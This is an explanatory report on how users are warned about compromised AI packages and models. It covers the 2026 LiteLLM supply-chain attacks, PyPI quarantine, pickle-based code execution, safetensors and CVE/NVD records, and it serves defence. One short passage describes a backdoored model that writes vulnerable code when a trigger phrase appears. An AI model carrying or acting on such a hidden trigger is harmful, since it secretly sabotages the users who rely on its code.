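# How Users Are Warned About Compromised AI Packages and Models

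## What a warning is about and the steps it passes through

Developers build AI applications largely from parts that other people publish. They install software packages from a package registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript, and download trained models from a model hub, such as Hugging Face. Some of these parts are flawed, and a few are malicious. Whoever discovers a problem has to warn everyone who has the part installed, usually without knowing who they are. A loose collection of registries, databases, companies and government bodies passes these warnings along. How well they do it depends on the type of part and on whether the aim is to keep it from new users or to reach the people who already have it.

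### What an AI application consists of

A package is a bundle of ready-made code with a name and a version number. If a piece of software needs a package, that package is its dependency. Packages have dependencies too, so installing one often brings in dozens. A dependency is transitive when another dependency pulls it in and the developer never chose it. An imaginary customer-service chatbot might look like this:

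```
support-bot                          the application
├── dspy                             dependency the developer chose
│   └── litellm (1.64.0 or newer)    transitive dependency
│       └── httpx                    transitive dependency
└── a language model                 download from a model hub
    ├── weights
    ├── configuration
    └── tokenizer
```

DSPy is a framework for writing programs around language models, LiteLLM lets an application call many companies' models in one way, and httpx makes web requests. The chatbot's developer typed only "dspy". The version requirement in the tree comes from LM Market Cap; the security company SOCRadar (2026) also lists MLflow, CrewAI, OpenHands and Arize Phoenix among the packages that can also install LiteLLM. The lower branch is a model artefact, the set of files that makes up a trained model: its weights, settings, the tokenizer that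 splits text into pieces, and sometimes code.

When a requirement includes the words "or newer", an installer normally fetches the newest release that fits, so the same command can deliver different code from one day to the next. A developer can prevent this by pinning (naming one exact version) or by keeping a lock file, which records the exact version and checksum of every package in the tree. Many people do neither. PyPI's *Incident Report* on two attacks of March 2026 estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installs were unpinned and fetched the latest version every time.

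One person this caught was a developer at the company FutureSearch, who described it in *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor*. The code editor Cursor had launched a small helper program, and an installer automatically downloaded an unpinned dependency for it that contained malware. According to SOCRadar, the March malware ran whenever Python started, even if nothing had loaded LiteLLM.

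### Four things to warn about

The most familiar kind of warning is about a vulnerability, an unintended flaw that an attacker could exploit. LiteLLM (2026) had one in the part of its gateway that checks users' keys, where an attacker could insert commands to the database behind it. Someone reported the flaw through the company's bug bounty, which pays for such reports. The company fixed it and then published the details. The flaw affects versions 1.81.16 through 1.83.6, and users can remove it by upgrading to 1.83.7 or later.

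A malicious package has no safe version to upgrade to, because its author published it to do damage. Its name is often a slight misspelling or variation of a popular package's name, a trick known as typosquatting. Another trick, dependency confusion, is to give the package the same name as a company's internal one and hope that the company's installers fetch the public copy. PyPI's staff say that most malware on the registry arrives as new packages, among the 700 to 800 projects that people create there daily. SC Media's *PyPI repositories targeted by malicious 'Chimera-Sandbox Extensions'* describes one that targeted AI developers. It posed as an add-on to Chimera, which developers use to build AI applications, and tried to steal their cloud access tokens. The remedy for a malicious package is to remove it and assume that it has already stolen the data it targeted.

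In a compromised release, someone gains access to a genuine, well-known package and publishes a harmful version of it, as happened to LiteLLM in March 2026 and again in October. The usual signs of trustworthiness don't help, because the name is right, the package has millions of users, and the release comes from the real publisher's account. Even a cryptographic signature may be valid, since LiteLLM admits that its own release pipeline built, signed and published the malicious version in October. The ordinary advice to keep everything up to date also puts users at risk, because the newest version is the dangerous one and a team that hasn't updated for a month is unaffected. PyPI's staff therefore recommend a dependency cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore very recent releases, though they concede that it can also delay an urgent security fix.

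Some collectors of warnings separate malicious code from accidental flaws. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) runs a public collection of malicious-package reports that covers typosquatting, dependency confusion and account takeovers, but explicitly excludes vulnerability reports.

The fourth case is a model that is harmful in one of two ways. Its files may contain code that runs on the user's machine, which makes it much like a malicious package. Or someone may have trained harmful behaviour into its weights. For instance, a model could write sound programs unless the request contains a certain phrase, and then write programs with a security vulnerability. Such a file contains only numbers, with no hostile code for a malware scanner to find, so detecting the harm is a different and harder problem.

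### Why some model files can run code

A model's weights are a very large set of numbers, arranged in arrays called tensors. Sharing them requires saving them to a file, and for years Python users usually did this with pickle, the language's built-in method for saving objects. The news site LWN describes pickle as an integral part of several machine-learning file formats.

A pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding saved objects. It identifies functions and classes only by name. When the loading program reaches a function's name, it imports the module and fetches the function from it. Another instruction can make the program call that function with arguments from the file. Model files normally use these calls to rebuild their tensors, but a malicious file can name `os.system`, the Python function that runs a line of text as an operating system command, and supply the command. The command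 runs during loading, before anyone uses the model, and with whatever access the user has.

The manual page for Python's *pickle* module opens with a warning from the language's developers: "Only unpickle data you trust." They suggest signing files to guard against tampering, but this only catches changes made after the signing, so it doesn't protect against a publisher who was hostile from the start. Programmers can also restrict which functions a pickle may fetch, though this takes extra work. For untrusted data, the developers suggest simpler formats such as JSON, a plain-text format for structured data, because reading a JSON file does not in itself let its author run code.

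Safetensors takes roughly that approach. Hugging Face created the format because it needed a way to share weights that couldn't execute code, according to its *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026). A safetensors file has a JSON header of at most 100 megabytes, which describes the tensors, followed by the raw numbers. The format has no place for an instruction to call a function. It is now the default for distributing models on the company's hub.

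PyTorch's *Safetensors*, the format's page at its new home, states that loading a safetensors file cannot run arbitrary code. The format is designed to prevent this, but the program that reads the file could still have a bug. Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI commissioned an outside audit to look for one. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that the auditors found no critical flaw that led to code execution. They did find missing checks that allowed polyglot files, which are valid in two formats at once, and the developers fixed the problem. The post also notes that nobody can prove the absence of flaws.

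Safetensors also protects only against malicious code, and only in the weights file. An older Hugging Face documentation page, *What is safetensors ?*, points out that a safetensors file contains exactly the same data as its pickle-based counterpart, so a behaviour trained into the weights survives the conversion. If a model's publisher ships a Python script with the weights, a user who runs the script is trusting the publisher as much as before.

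### The steps of a warning

Whatever has gone wrong, a warning that does its whole job passes through six steps.

1. Detection: somebody notices. It may be a security firm that scans new releases, or a user with an odd symptom. The FutureSearch developer's first clue was a laptop that had begun to stutter.
2. Report: the finder tells someone who can act, usually the registry, the hub or the package's maintainers.
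3. Block: the registry or hub stops handing out the harmful files. PyPI can quarantine a project, which temporarily prevents anyone from installing it while staff examine the report.
4. Record: someone publishes an advisory, a statement of which versions of a component have the problem and what to do about it.
5. Match: a user, or more often a tool, compares the advisory with a list of what the user has installed.
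6. Action: a person reads the result and upgrades, removes the package or replaces stolen passwords.

The record may take several forms at once. GitLab's *GHSA-5mg7-485q-xm76* (2026) is a page about the March attack on LiteLLM, written in ordinary English, with advice to revoke and replace any exposed credentials. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* covers the same attack as structured data, with fields for the registry, the package name and the affected versions. Software needs structured data like this to do the matching. A feed is a stream or database of such machine-readable advisories. Many advisories for vulnerabilities also carry a CVE ID, a public identifier for one vulnerability, so that people using different databases can tell they mean the same flaw. For example, the LiteLLM database flaw is CVE-2026-42208.

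For an unintended vulnerability, the steps run in a different order. Registries don't normally block a package for this kind of bug, and attackers read advisories too. *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a long-standing American clearing house for vulnerability reports, warns that telling the public about a problem without offering a remedy can give attackers the advantage until one arrives. The customary answer is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports in private, the maintainers prepare a fix, and the advisory normally comes out with it. OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* has maintainers set up a private place to work on patches and an embargo list of parties to tell early. If a maintainer stops answering, some finders publish anyway. CERT/CC's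 *An Overview of the Coordination Process* accepts this but recommends sending the maintainer a draft first.

LiteLLM plans to extend the private phase further by distributing fixes for the most severe flaws through a private registry before publishing them. It argues that AI agents can now use a public patch to work out an attack before users have upgraded. The change should help organisations with access to the registry. The delay hides the flaws from attackers, but it also leaves everyone else exposed for longer without knowing it.

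Secrecy makes much less sense for a malicious package or a compromised release, because the attacker already knows about it and users keep installing it while the warning is withheld.

### Two delays

"How long did the warning take?" has two answers, which people easily run together.

*Delay until new installs stop* = detection + report + block

*Delay until someone already affected knows* = detection + report + record + match + reading

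Each term is the time that step takes, except that the block and the record are both timed from when the report arrives. In an invented example, a harmful release appears at 09:00 on Monday. Somebody notices after an hour and takes 15 minutes to report it, and the registry blocks it an hour after that. New installs stop at 11:15, so the first delay is 2 hours 15 minutes. One team had already installed the release at 09:30. An advisory comes out five hours after the report, the team's scanner picks it up eleven hours later in its nightly run, and an engineer reads the alert seven hours after that, at 09:15 on Tuesday. The second delay is therefore 24 hours 15 minutes.

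If the registry had blocked the release as soon as the report came in, the first delay would have fallen to 1 hour 15 minutes, but the second would have stayed the same because it doesn't depend on when the release is blocked. A block protects only people who haven't installed the release yet, so it wouldn't help the team that installed it at 09:30, whose passwords have already been stolen. Faster detection and reporting shorten both delays.

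The October attack on LiteLLM shows how much the delays can differ in length. Several security firms spotted the release within six minutes, according to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026), yet it stayed on PyPI for about an hour and three quarters. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) adds that tampered Docker images remained available for almost an hour longer, so the first delay has to be worked out separately for each distribution channel. The attacker began testing stolen cloud credentials about four and a half hours after taking them. By then the release was blocked everywhere, but that didn't help the victims, and updating to a clean version wouldn't have helped them either. They needed to hear about the theft and replace the credentials within those four and a half hours.

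News can reach users before the formal record does. Much of the press and several security companies cited the FutureSearch developer's blog post as their source, and an engineer who happened to read it could act without waiting for any scanner. But this depends on luck and favours people who follow security news.

The second delay also has no guaranteed end. Once a registry acts, no one can newly install the compromised package from it, but a user who keeps no list of installed packages may never match the warning to their own system. A list of what is installed today may not be enough, since many companies build software on temporary machines that are deleted after a few minutes, along with the evidence of what they installed. For this reason, LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) includes scripts from volunteers that search old build logs for the bad versions. Checking a suspect machine directly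 can also be risky. TecnoAndroid reports that in October, starting Python or its installer to check for the malicious release was enough to set off the malware.

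## How package registries learn of a bad release and block it

PyPI publishes uploads immediately, without reviewing them first, so the registry tends to learn about a harmful release from outsiders after people have begun to install it. The exposure window is the time from the release's publication until nobody can install it.

### From a report to a removal on PyPI

PyPI added a "Report project as malware" feature in 2024. Staff can check a report much more easily if it points to the harmful code. OSV's record of the March 2026 attack on LiteLLM links to the harmful lines in Inspector, a PyPI website where people can read a package's files without installing it.

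PyPI also works with security researchers who scan the registry regularly and report malware through faster channels. It treats some of them as trusted reporters and gives their reports extra weight. Once the reports about a project carry enough weight, PyPI's software quarantines the project without waiting for staff. PyPI's account of the March attacks doesn't give the threshold.

A quarantine covers the whole project, including its harmless versions. LiteLLM's quarantine also barred the maintainers from modifying the project, according to the notice on its page, which is reproduced in Pluto Security's *Analyzing the Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM*. Locking out the maintainers is sensible because the attacker may be using one of their accounts.

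Blocking the good versions also disrupts legitimate users, however. HackerNoon's *I Spent 48 Hours Responding to the LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*, written during the quarantine, notes that no version of LiteLLM was available. PyPI had lifted the block by 20:15 UTC, according to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), so users may have gone without the package for about seven hours. A mistaken quarantine would cause the same outage with no benefit, which is a good reason not to let a single anonymous report trigger one.

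After the block, PyPI's administrators review the project and either restore or remove it. They seem to restore very few. *Project Quarantine* (2024) reports that PyPI had quarantined about 140 projects since that August and released one of them. Most of those projects were presumably malicious from the start, so staff could delete them whole. A hijacked project takes more work. In March, PyPI's staff contacted the maintainers of LiteLLM, helped them replace their publishing tokens and removed the bad releases before reopening the project.

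A yanked release stays on the registry, unlike a removed one. Installers skip a yanked release unless someone asks for that exact version. Yanking is fine for a release with a bug, but malware has to be removed.

The 700 to 800 new projects a day don't include new versions of existing projects, which is where compromised releases appear. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook cites PyPI's figure of 3.9 million new files in 2025, or nearly 11,000 a day, and describes the team defending the registry as smaller than most companies' on-call rotation.

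### How npm differs

npm, which GitHub owns, also has a link for reporting malware on each package's page. According to npm's help page *Reporting malware in an npm package*, staff confirm the report, remove the package, publish a harmless placeholder under its name and issue an advisory. The placeholder stops another attacker from taking the vacant name.

npm's help page doesn't describe a reversible block like PyPI's quarantine. If npm's staff must confirm a report before acting, users remain exposed while the staff check it. However, npm's removal procedure includes an advisory, while on PyPI the advisory is a separate task. In the LiteLLM case, it came hours after the block.

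Both registries struggle with worms, which use one developer's stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of that developer's packages, and so spread to other developers. A reporting system that handles one project at a time is badly suited to an attack that compromises many at once. After a worm named Shai-Hulud spread through npm in September 2025, GitHub removed more than 500 compromised packages and blocked uploads that contained known traces of the worm. In May 2026, LiteLLM told its users about a related attack, "Mini Shai-Hulud", which published malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, including version 2.4.6 of `mistralai`, the Python client for the AI company Mistral.

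### PyPI closes its old releases

A release on PyPI is a version number with one or more files under it, typically a source archive and several "wheels", which are ready-built copies for particular operating systems and Python versions. Until July 2026, a maintainer, or anyone who had stolen the maintainer's token, could add a file to a release of any age.

This gap was serious because an attacker could add a malicious wheel to an old, trusted version. If a company had pinned a three-year-old version, its installer might have chosen the new file because it best matched the machine. Pinning the version number wouldn't have prevented this, but a lock file with checksums would have, since the new file's checksum wouldn't have been on the list.

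PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) announced a limit that stops attackers from adding malicious files to older releases. PyPI's developers merged the change on 8 July. The registry's staff knew of no attacker who had used this method, and thought this was only because attackers hadn't realised it was possible. Developers had first discussed a limit in January 2024, but some projects relied on adding files to existing releases to support new versions of Python. The LiteLLM and telnyx attacks revived the discussion. PyPI's staff then checked the 15,000 most popular packages and found only 56 that had added a wheel for Python 3.14 more than 14 days after the release.

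The rule has some minor drawbacks. One user in the discussion thread *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI?* complained that it also applies to TestPyPI, the practice copy of the registry, and had broken a nightly test that kept reusing one version number. PyPI advises users not to rely on the rule yet, because software has no standard way to check whether a release is closed.

The rule helps with warnings because it prevents old releases on PyPI from containing a mix of malicious and safe files, which would be hard to describe in an advisory that lists bad versions. But an attacker with a stolen token can still publish a new version, as happened in both attacks on LiteLLM.

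### LiteLLM, 24 March 2026

The attack began with Trivy, a security scanner made by Aqua. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) attributes the campaign to TeamPCP, a criminal group that compromised Trivy on 19 March and tools from the security company Checkmarx on 23 March. Aqua had replaced its credentials after an earlier break-in, which it disclosed on 1 March, but it didn't revoke all the old ones at the same time. It thinks the attacker may have used an old credential that still worked to steal the new ones.

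LiteLLM ran Trivy in its build process, and according to PyPI, the compromised scanner exposed a token for publishing LiteLLM. It took longer to establish how the compromised version got into the build. The security company BoostSecurity inspected build logs in which LiteLLM had installed Trivy as an ordinary system package, and found only a clean version. In a July post, PyPI instead attributed the exposure to the Trivy GitHub Action, a ready-made automated task. LiteLLM had referred to the action by a label that can be moved to different code.

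The attacker uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and 1.82.8 at 10:52. Version 1.82.8 contained a file that Python processes every time it starts. Because of a bug in the malware, the file launched another copy of Python, which processed the file again and launched another, and so on. The bug led to the attack's discovery when around 11,000 processes overwhelmed the laptop of Callum McMahon, a developer at FutureSearch, who had to force it to restart at 11:09.

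FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* contains the transcript of what he did next. He investigated with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, whose first diagnosis was that the strange processes were "not malware" and were probably its own. He kept asking, and at 11:40 it found the file. He then had it download a fresh copy into an isolated container to confirm that the malware came from PyPI. He emailed PyPI's security address at 11:58 and LiteLLM at 12:00. FutureSearch concludes that AI tools let developers with no security training raise the alarm much faster. The transcript gives this some support, since he went from a crashed laptop to a confirmed report in under an hour, but he wouldn't have reported anything if he had accepted the assistant's first diagnosis.

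PyPI measured 1 hour 19 minutes from the upload to the first report and another 1 hour 12 minutes to the quarantine, for a total of 2 hours 32 minutes (the one-minute difference is presumably due to rounding). It received 13 reports through its malware-reporting button. Counting from the upload at 10:39, the first report came at 11:58, the same minute as McMahon's email, and the quarantine at about 13:11. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* and the security company Integrity360 both put the quarantine at 13:38, which would be about three hours after the upload. PyPI is probably right, because its staff can check the times in their own systems.

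Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* claims that the company's automated tools detected and blocked the compromised releases within seconds. Sonatype sells those tools, so the claim needs some caution. If the claim is true, Sonatype's customers were protected well over an hour before PyPI received its first report.

### How many installs were bad

PyPI counted over 119,000 downloads of the two versions during the window. It puts LiteLLM's normal traffic at 15 to 20 million installs a week, or roughly 1,700 a minute. The window lasted 152 minutes, so:

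*Expected installs* = 1,700 × 152 ≈ 258,000

*Share that fetched a bad version* = 119,000 ÷ 258,000 ≈ 46%

This is how PyPI estimated that 40 to 50% of installs were unpinned. The two ends of its range for weekly traffic give 53% and 39%. Snyk's higher figure for normal traffic, 3.4 million downloads a day, would bring the share down to about a third. All of these estimates assume that traffic around midday on a Tuesday is average for the week. If it is higher than average, the true share is lower.

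The 119,000 downloads also don't indicate how many organisations were affected. An automated build may install the same package on a new temporary machine dozens of times a day, and security companies download suspicious releases to study them.

If the download rate was even, the bad versions were downloaded about 780 times a minute, or roughly 56,000 times in the 72 minutes between the first report and the quarantine. At that rate, more than half of all the downloads came in the 79 minutes before the first report, so even an instant response to it would not have prevented them.

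### Why other accounts say 46 minutes

Many people read a much smaller download count, 47,000 in 46 minutes, which FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* reported the day after the attack. Willison (2026), in *LiteLLM Hack*, relayed the exact count, 46,996, which FutureSearch's Daniel Hnyk had taken from PyPI's public download data. HackerNoon's article puts the quarantine at around 11:25 UTC, 46 minutes after the first upload, and LiteLLM also told users the versions were live for "about 40 minutes".

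The 46 minutes can't be right, and FutureSearch's own transcript shows why. McMahon downloaded the malicious version from PyPI at 11:58, more than half an hour after the supposed quarantine. Where the figure came from is unclear. The count itself may be perfectly good for the period it covers. It fits within PyPI's total, leaving about 72,000 downloads for the remaining 106 minutes. (PyPI's 46% has nothing to do with the 46 minutes.)

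A company that relied on the mistaken 46-minute window when searching its records for the bad release would have cleared a machine that installed LiteLLM at noon. The search scripts that LiteLLM shared had a milder version of this problem. By default, they covered jobs that started between 08:00 and 12:44, missing roughly the last 27 minutes before the quarantine, or about 21,000 downloads at the average rate. LiteLLM's written advice was safer because it told everyone who had installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 to check.

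FutureSearch also found that 2,337 packages on PyPI depend on LiteLLM, and 88% of them allowed the bad versions. This is consistent with PyPI's estimate of 40 to 50%, which is a share of installs. FutureSearch counted packages, whose authors often leave version requirements loose on purpose.

### When each warning appeared

The warnings about the March attack came out over more than a day. Red Sky Alliance's *LiteLLM PYTHON*, which reposts Snyk's timeline, dates the first public warning to 11:48, when someone opened issue 24512 on LiteLLM's GitHub page. Ten hours later, Coopersmith (2026) posted about the attack on oss-security, a public mailing list for open-source security, in *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added*. The next day, in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*, Schaumann (2026) shared links to the formal advisories with the list.

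| Time (UTC) | Warning | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 24 March, 11:48 | GitHub issue 24512 | Red Sky Alliance |
| 11:58 | Private email to PyPI | FutureSearch |
| 12:02 | Blog post, then Reddit two minutes later | FutureSearch |
| 12:36 | Hacker News discussion | Red Sky Alliance |
| about 13:11 | Quarantine | PyPI (calculated from its intervals) |
| 16:15 | PYSEC-2026-2 | OSV |
| 21:53 | First oss-security message about LiteLLM | Coopersmith |
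| 25 March, by 14:30 | GitHub advisory GHSA-5mg7-485q-xm76 | Schaumann |

PYSEC-2026-2 was the first dated entry that a scanner could match automatically. It came out about three hours after the quarantine, so it could help only people who already had the malware. Snyk and Sonatype also assigned the attack their own identifiers, and Snyk alerted its customers by email and with a banner in its product.

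People could still install the malware at 12:44, when, according to Integrity360, the attackers flooded the GitHub issue with automated comments and used compromised maintainer accounts to close it as "not planned". Pluto Security describes different accounts posting dozens of bland comments, such as "Thanks, that helped!", within seconds of each other. FutureSearch noted at 13:03 that the owner's account had closed the issue and that hundreds of bots were spamming it. BoostSecurity also concluded that the attackers had used a hijacked maintainer account to suppress the disclosure.

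A developer who checked the issue at 13:00 would therefore have seen what looked like a dismissed complaint with many satisfied replies. Attackers who control a project's accounts also control its official channel for warnings. But by 13:00 the news was also on Reddit and Hacker News, where a LiteLLM account couldn't close the discussions, and PyPI's process didn't depend on the issue.

The LiteLLM attack doesn't appear to have a CVE ID. The only other identifier in OSV's record is MAL-2026-2144, from a series for malicious packages. Some press reports gave a CVE ID anyway. Techzine's *TeamPCP vergiftigt Python-libraries via supply chain-aanval* used CVE-2026-33634, which belongs to the Trivy compromise, as the security site The CyberSec Guru explains. A team that searched its systems for that ID would have been looking for the wrong software.

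### telnyx and automatic quarantine

The same Trivy compromise exposed a publishing token for `telnyx`, a communications company's Python package, and an attacker added credential-stealing malware to the package, also in March. This time trusted reporters triggered the automatic quarantine, but the response was slower than for LiteLLM. PyPI measured 1 hour 45 minutes to the first report and another 1 hour 57 minutes to the quarantine, 3 hours 42 minutes in total.

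The automatic system probably took nearly two hours because it acts only once reports carry enough weight, and people still have to send those reports. Automation removes the wait for an administrator, which should help most at night and at weekends. LiteLLM's greater popularity may also have helped, since more users might notice a problem and report it.

### LiteLLM again, 21 October 2026

LiteLLM tightened its release process after March. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, the company moved releases to a private repository, signed its Docker images and let only one account publish, tied to a particular office laptop. It also adopted Trusted Publishers, a PyPI feature that replaces long-lived publishing tokens with short-lived ones. But in the week of the October attack, it had temporarily widened release permissions so that two engineers could send bug fixes to customers every day.

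Help Net Security reports that the attacker used one LiteLLM engineer's GitHub account to alter the release process and start a release, a second engineer's to approve it, and a third's to delete the logs. The altered process took its code from "Berri-AI/litellm", a lookalike of the real repository, "BerriAI/litellm". The attacker had apparently found the engineers' access tokens in the logs of an internal LiteLLM server that was open to the internet. These details come from the first two days. LiteLLM has since warned that some of its early statements were wrong or incomplete, and published a definitive account on 23 October.

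Version 1.107.0 went up on PyPI at 11:39 UTC and was gone by 13:23. The company's Docker images, which package LiteLLM with everything it needs to run, were not affected by the March attack because their build used pinned versions. In October they were infected too, because the attacker controlled the release process. According to TecnoAndroid, the infected images were available on GitHub's container registry from 11:46 to 13:51 and on Docker Hub until 14:20.

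PyPI's staff don't control either service, so a quarantine on PyPI doesn't stop anyone from downloading an infected image. The affected labels included `latest`, the Docker equivalent of an unpinned install, which users choose when they want the newest version.

The PyPI window was about 50 minutes shorter than in March, but LiteLLM had become more popular. The security company Socket put its downloads at about 23 million a week, or about 237,000 in 104 minutes. If the unpinned share was still around 46%, about 109,000 installs fetched the malware, nearly as many as in March. This is only an extrapolation, and it leaves out the Docker images.

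### Earlier cases

In December 2022, an attacker used dependency confusion against PyTorch by uploading a malicious package to PyPI with the same name as `torchtriton`, a component that PyTorch distributed from its own server for its nightly test builds. People who installed a nightly build on Linux with pip between 25 and 30 December could receive the malicious package instead. PyTorch renamed its component and put a harmless placeholder on PyPI.

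In December 2024, an attacker compromised the release process of Ultralytics, which makes popular image-recognition software. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) describes how the attacker poisoned a cache used by the project's automated build, which then published a cryptocurrency miner in version 8.3.41. The maintainers released 8.3.42 as a replacement, but the build was still infected, so anyone who followed the usual advice to upgrade got the malware again. Two days later, the attacker published two more bad versions with an old PyPI token that nobody had revoked.

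| Package | Date | How the attacker got in | Time on PyPI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| torchtriton | December 2022 | Same name as a component on PyTorch's server | About 5 days |
| ultralytics 8.3.41 | December 2024 | Poisoned build cache | About 12 hours |
| ultralytics 8.3.42 | December 2024 | Same infected build | About 1 hour |
| litellm 1.82.7, 1.82.8 | March 2026 | Stolen publishing token | 2 h 32 min |
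| telnyx | March 2026 | Stolen publishing token | 3 h 42 min |
| litellm 1.107.0 | October 2026 | Stolen GitHub tokens | 1 h 43 min (Docker Hub: 2 h 33 min) |

This table is not good evidence of a steady improvement, because it has only six entries, all of them famous, and `torchtriton` was up over Christmas, when the response may have been slower. In the three cases from 2026, PyPI or the project stopped the release within a few hours, but thousands of people were installing LiteLLM every minute or two.

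### How long malicious packages usually stay up

Studies that cover many packages give much longer times. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (Ohm, Plate and colleagues, 2020) covers 174 malicious packages from 2015 to 2019, taken from npm, PyPI and RubyGems (the registry for the Ruby language). On average, a package had been available for 209 days before anyone publicly reported it. A few packages that survived for years raise an average like this, and the sample contains only packages that somebody eventually caught. Many were also obscure lookalikes with few users to notice anything wrong.

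PyPI's review of 2025 suggests that the registry now acts fairly quickly once it receives a report. It handled more than 2,000 malware reports that year, 66% of them within four hours and 92% within a day. These times exclude the period before anyone sent a report, which made up most of Ohm and colleagues' 209 days and slightly more than half of the LiteLLM window in March.

A package deleted from PyPI can remain on mirrors, which are copies of the registry that universities, companies and cloud providers run to give their users faster downloads. *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem* (Guo et al., 2023) collected 4,669 malicious package files and checked mirrors around the world for packages that people had already reported. Over 72% of those packages stayed on mirrors for an extended period after their discovery. People who use these mirrors can install a package long after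 PyPI deleted it, and PyPI's staff can't quarantine it there.

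## CVE identifiers and the National Vulnerability Database

People who already have a flawed package need a published record, and the best-known vulnerability records come from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program. The American non-profit MITRE runs it, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) pays for it. The programme authorises companies, projects and researchers, known as CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), to assign CVE IDs and write the records.

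The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) separately from the CVE program. The NVD copies every CVE record. Until April 2026, NIST also aimed to give each one a severity score, a weakness type and a standard product name that scanners can match.

### One vLLM flaw, from report to product name

vLLM is a program that runs language models on a server. Some models come with a settings file that names an activation function, a small mathematical step in the model, and vLLM imports whatever function the file names. To keep this safe, vLLM checked that the name began with `torch.nn.modules.`, but it made the check with an `assert` statement, which Python leaves out when it runs in optimised mode. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-50140* (2026), a copy of the advisory, explains that an attacker could therefore publish a model on Hugging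 Face with a crafted settings file and run code on a server that loaded it. The attack needed optimised mode and a particular type of model. Safetensors wouldn't have helped, because the dangerous text was in the settings.

The finder reported the flaw through huntr, a bug bounty site, and through GitHub, vLLM's preferred channel. The dates below come from that advisory, the CVE Program's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026) and NVD's *CVE-2026-41523*.

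| Date (2026) | Who | What they did or added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 April | The finder | Private report through huntr |
| 20 April | GitHub, as the CNA | Reserved the CVE ID |
| 16 June | vLLM | Public advisory |
| 22 June | GitHub | CVE record with a description, affected versions, a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, two weakness types and links |
| 23 June | CISA | Assessment for setting priorities: no known exploitation, not automatable, total technical impact |
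| 24 June | NIST | Standard product name and version range |
| By 7 July | Red Hat | List of its own products that contain vLLM, with links to fixes |

GitHub had already filled in the score and weakness types, so NIST only had to add the product name, which it did about 42 hours after the record was published.

The longer delay was between the advisory, which was public on 16 June, and the CVE record, which GitHub published six days later. GitLab's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026) is also dated 16 June. Some organisations appear to wait for the CVE record. Red Hat's *Bug 2491582 (CVE-2026-41523)* (2026), for example, was opened 43 minutes after the record appeared. A scanner that needed NIST's product name could not have found the flaw until 24 June, eight days after the advisory made the details available to attackers.

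The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) say that a CNA must publish the record within 72 hours of publicly disclosing an ID that it assigned. If somebody else discloses the ID, the CNA "should" publish within 72 hours of finding out, but doesn't have to. Here vLLM wrote the advisory and GitHub hosted it, so it's debatable which rule applies. Six days is too long under the binding rule, and probably under the recommendation too.

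People who get vLLM as part of another company's product may wait much longer for a fix. NVD's record for an earlier vLLM flaw, *CVE-2026-22778*, is dated 2 February, and Red Hat was still adding links to fixes on 29 June.

### Why a missing product name hides a flaw

The name that NIST added on 24 June was:

```
cpe:2.3:a:vllm:vllm:*:*:*:*:*:*:*:*
versions up to (excluding) 0.22.0
```

This is a CPE (Common Platform Enumeration) name. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* describes CPE as a standard naming scheme for hardware, operating systems and applications. The `a` stands for application, and the vendor and product follow it.

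A scanner that relies on CPE first lists the software on a machine and works out a CPE name for each item. It then searches NVD for records with the same name and a version range that includes the installed version. If a record has no CPE name, the search doesn't return it, even if its description begins with "vLLM". The scanner doesn't report an error, so the user sees the same result as for software with no known flaws.

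The CNA's own data is a poor substitute. GitHub's record gives the vendor as "vllm-project", while NIST's name has "vllm", so a program that looks for an exact match would treat them as different products. GitHub also wrote the affected range as "< 0.22.0" in the field for a version number, while other CNAs put the start and end of the range in separate fields. Red Hat supplied CPE names only for its own products, so they don't match a copy of vLLM from PyPI.

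Scanners that look up packages by their registry names avoid the problem, though they need a database that uses those names.

### NIST stops enriching every record

NIST (2026) announced on 15 April that it would no longer try to enrich every CVE record. Submissions had risen by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in the first quarter of 2026 they were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. NIST had enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year, but was still falling behind.

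The Hacker News (2026) lists the three kinds of vulnerability that NIST now gives priority:

- those in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue
- those in software that the federal government uses
- those in "critical software", which an executive order defines by features such as running with elevated privileges or controlling access to data.

KEV is a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. It is far shorter than the full CVE list, so it helps a team decide what to fix first. But it can't give early warning, because a flaw qualifies only after someone has been attacked through it.

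Everything else still gets an NVD entry, but NIST doesn't plan to enrich it. In its original announcement, NIST called these records "Not Scheduled", according to Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026). Two days later, NIST changed the wording for new records to "Lowest Priority - not scheduled for immediate enrichment". It also moved its backlog of unenriched records published in the NVD before 1 March 2026 into "Not Scheduled". Anyone can email NIST to request enrichment of a particular record, which NIST will do "as resources allow".

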